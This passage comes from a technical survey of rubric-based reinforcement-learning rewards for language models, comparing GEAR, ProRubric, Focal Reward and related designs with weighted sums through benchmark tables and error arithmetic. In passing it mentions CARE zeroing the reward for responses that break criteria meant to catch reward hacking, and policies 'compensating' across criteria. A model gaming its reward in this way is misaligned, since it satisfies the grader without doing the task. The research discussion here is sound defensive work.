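| Reward | HealthBench subset | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 66.4 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 64.0 |
| Randomly rewired graph | 55.8 | 65.6 |
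| One retention factor for all arrows | 60.4 | 70.0 |
| Conditions written into the criteria, then summed | – | 69.9 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 72.6 |

GEAR improved on the weighted sum by 6.2 points on average, and by about as much when other models did the final grading. A sum recovered more than half of that gain once the conditions were written into the criteria, so the wording was part of the problem. The randomly rewired graph did slightly worse than the sum, so the gain depended on which criteria had their credit reduced.

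The strength of the reduction also has a fairly flat maximum. The chosen retention factors gave 72.6. Raising every factor to the power 0.5, which weakens the rule, gave 70.7, and squaring the factors gave 71.6.

It is less clear that the dependencies themselves explain the gain. When a response met both the parent and child criteria, GEAR kept only 27% of the child's credit in an automatic check, but 65% on cases labeled by people. GEAR may therefore work partly by lowering the weight of dependent criteria in all responses, which shifts weight toward the core criteria. A plain sum with those lower weights would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

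The benchmark scores are also weighted sums, so they can't show whether the policy stopped compensating. As a more independent check, human annotators compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method produced each one. They preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. They judged how well the answers matched the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

### What joint rules cost

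A strict joint rule often gives the policy nothing to learn from. Suppose a group has four independent criteria and half of the responses meet each one. Then only 6% of responses meet all four, and 60% of samples of eight responses contain none that do. If the reward depends only on that group, all eight responses in such a sample get the same score and GRPO makes no update. In the ProRubric study, the single-group version gave every response the same reward in 63% to 66% of samples, which may be why its coverage was 1.5 points lower.

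Joint rules also magnify a single judging error. If a response meets eight criteria and a judge wrongly rejects each one 5% of the time, a sum loses 5% of the credit on average, while a joint group loses all of it 34% of the time. The joint rule is safer against mistaken credit. If a judge wrongly accepts each unmet criterion 20% of the time, a group with three unmet criteria gets credit less than 1% of the time. Asking for one verdict on the whole group avoids multiplying separate errors, but gives the judge more to check at once.

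*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two strict rules with sums across six benchmarks. One is a veto that cuts off credit when a response breaks a hard requirement, and the other emphasizes the lowest-scoring criterion. The paper also tested a sum whose weights shift during training toward criteria that the best responses don't yet meet. The table gives average scores, and for the shifting weights it shows the better of two versions.

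| Policy | Veto | Lowest score emphasized | Equal weights | Weights chosen by GPT-4o | Shifting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 | 40.6 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.0 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.4 | 61.3 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

The strict rules scored about 3 to 5 points below the sums, and equal weights did about as well as GPT-4o's weights. Shifting the weights gained 1.4 to 2.5 points over the better fixed sum. These results are evidence against blaming the sum in general, although most of the benchmarks measure overall preference or writing quality, not appropriateness in medicine.

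Other designs keep the sum and apply a strict condition to only a few criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise the reward is the ordinary weighted sum, even if the response only partly meets one essential criterion. Their main comparison also changes other parts of the reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of this condition. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the sum by zero if a response violates any criterion written to catch reward hacking.

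Joint rules can also discourage thoroughness where it is useful. On ResearchQA, whose rubrics reward broad coverage of the scientific literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum 62.9. ProRubric's answers summarized the main methods and sometimes left out the less common ones.
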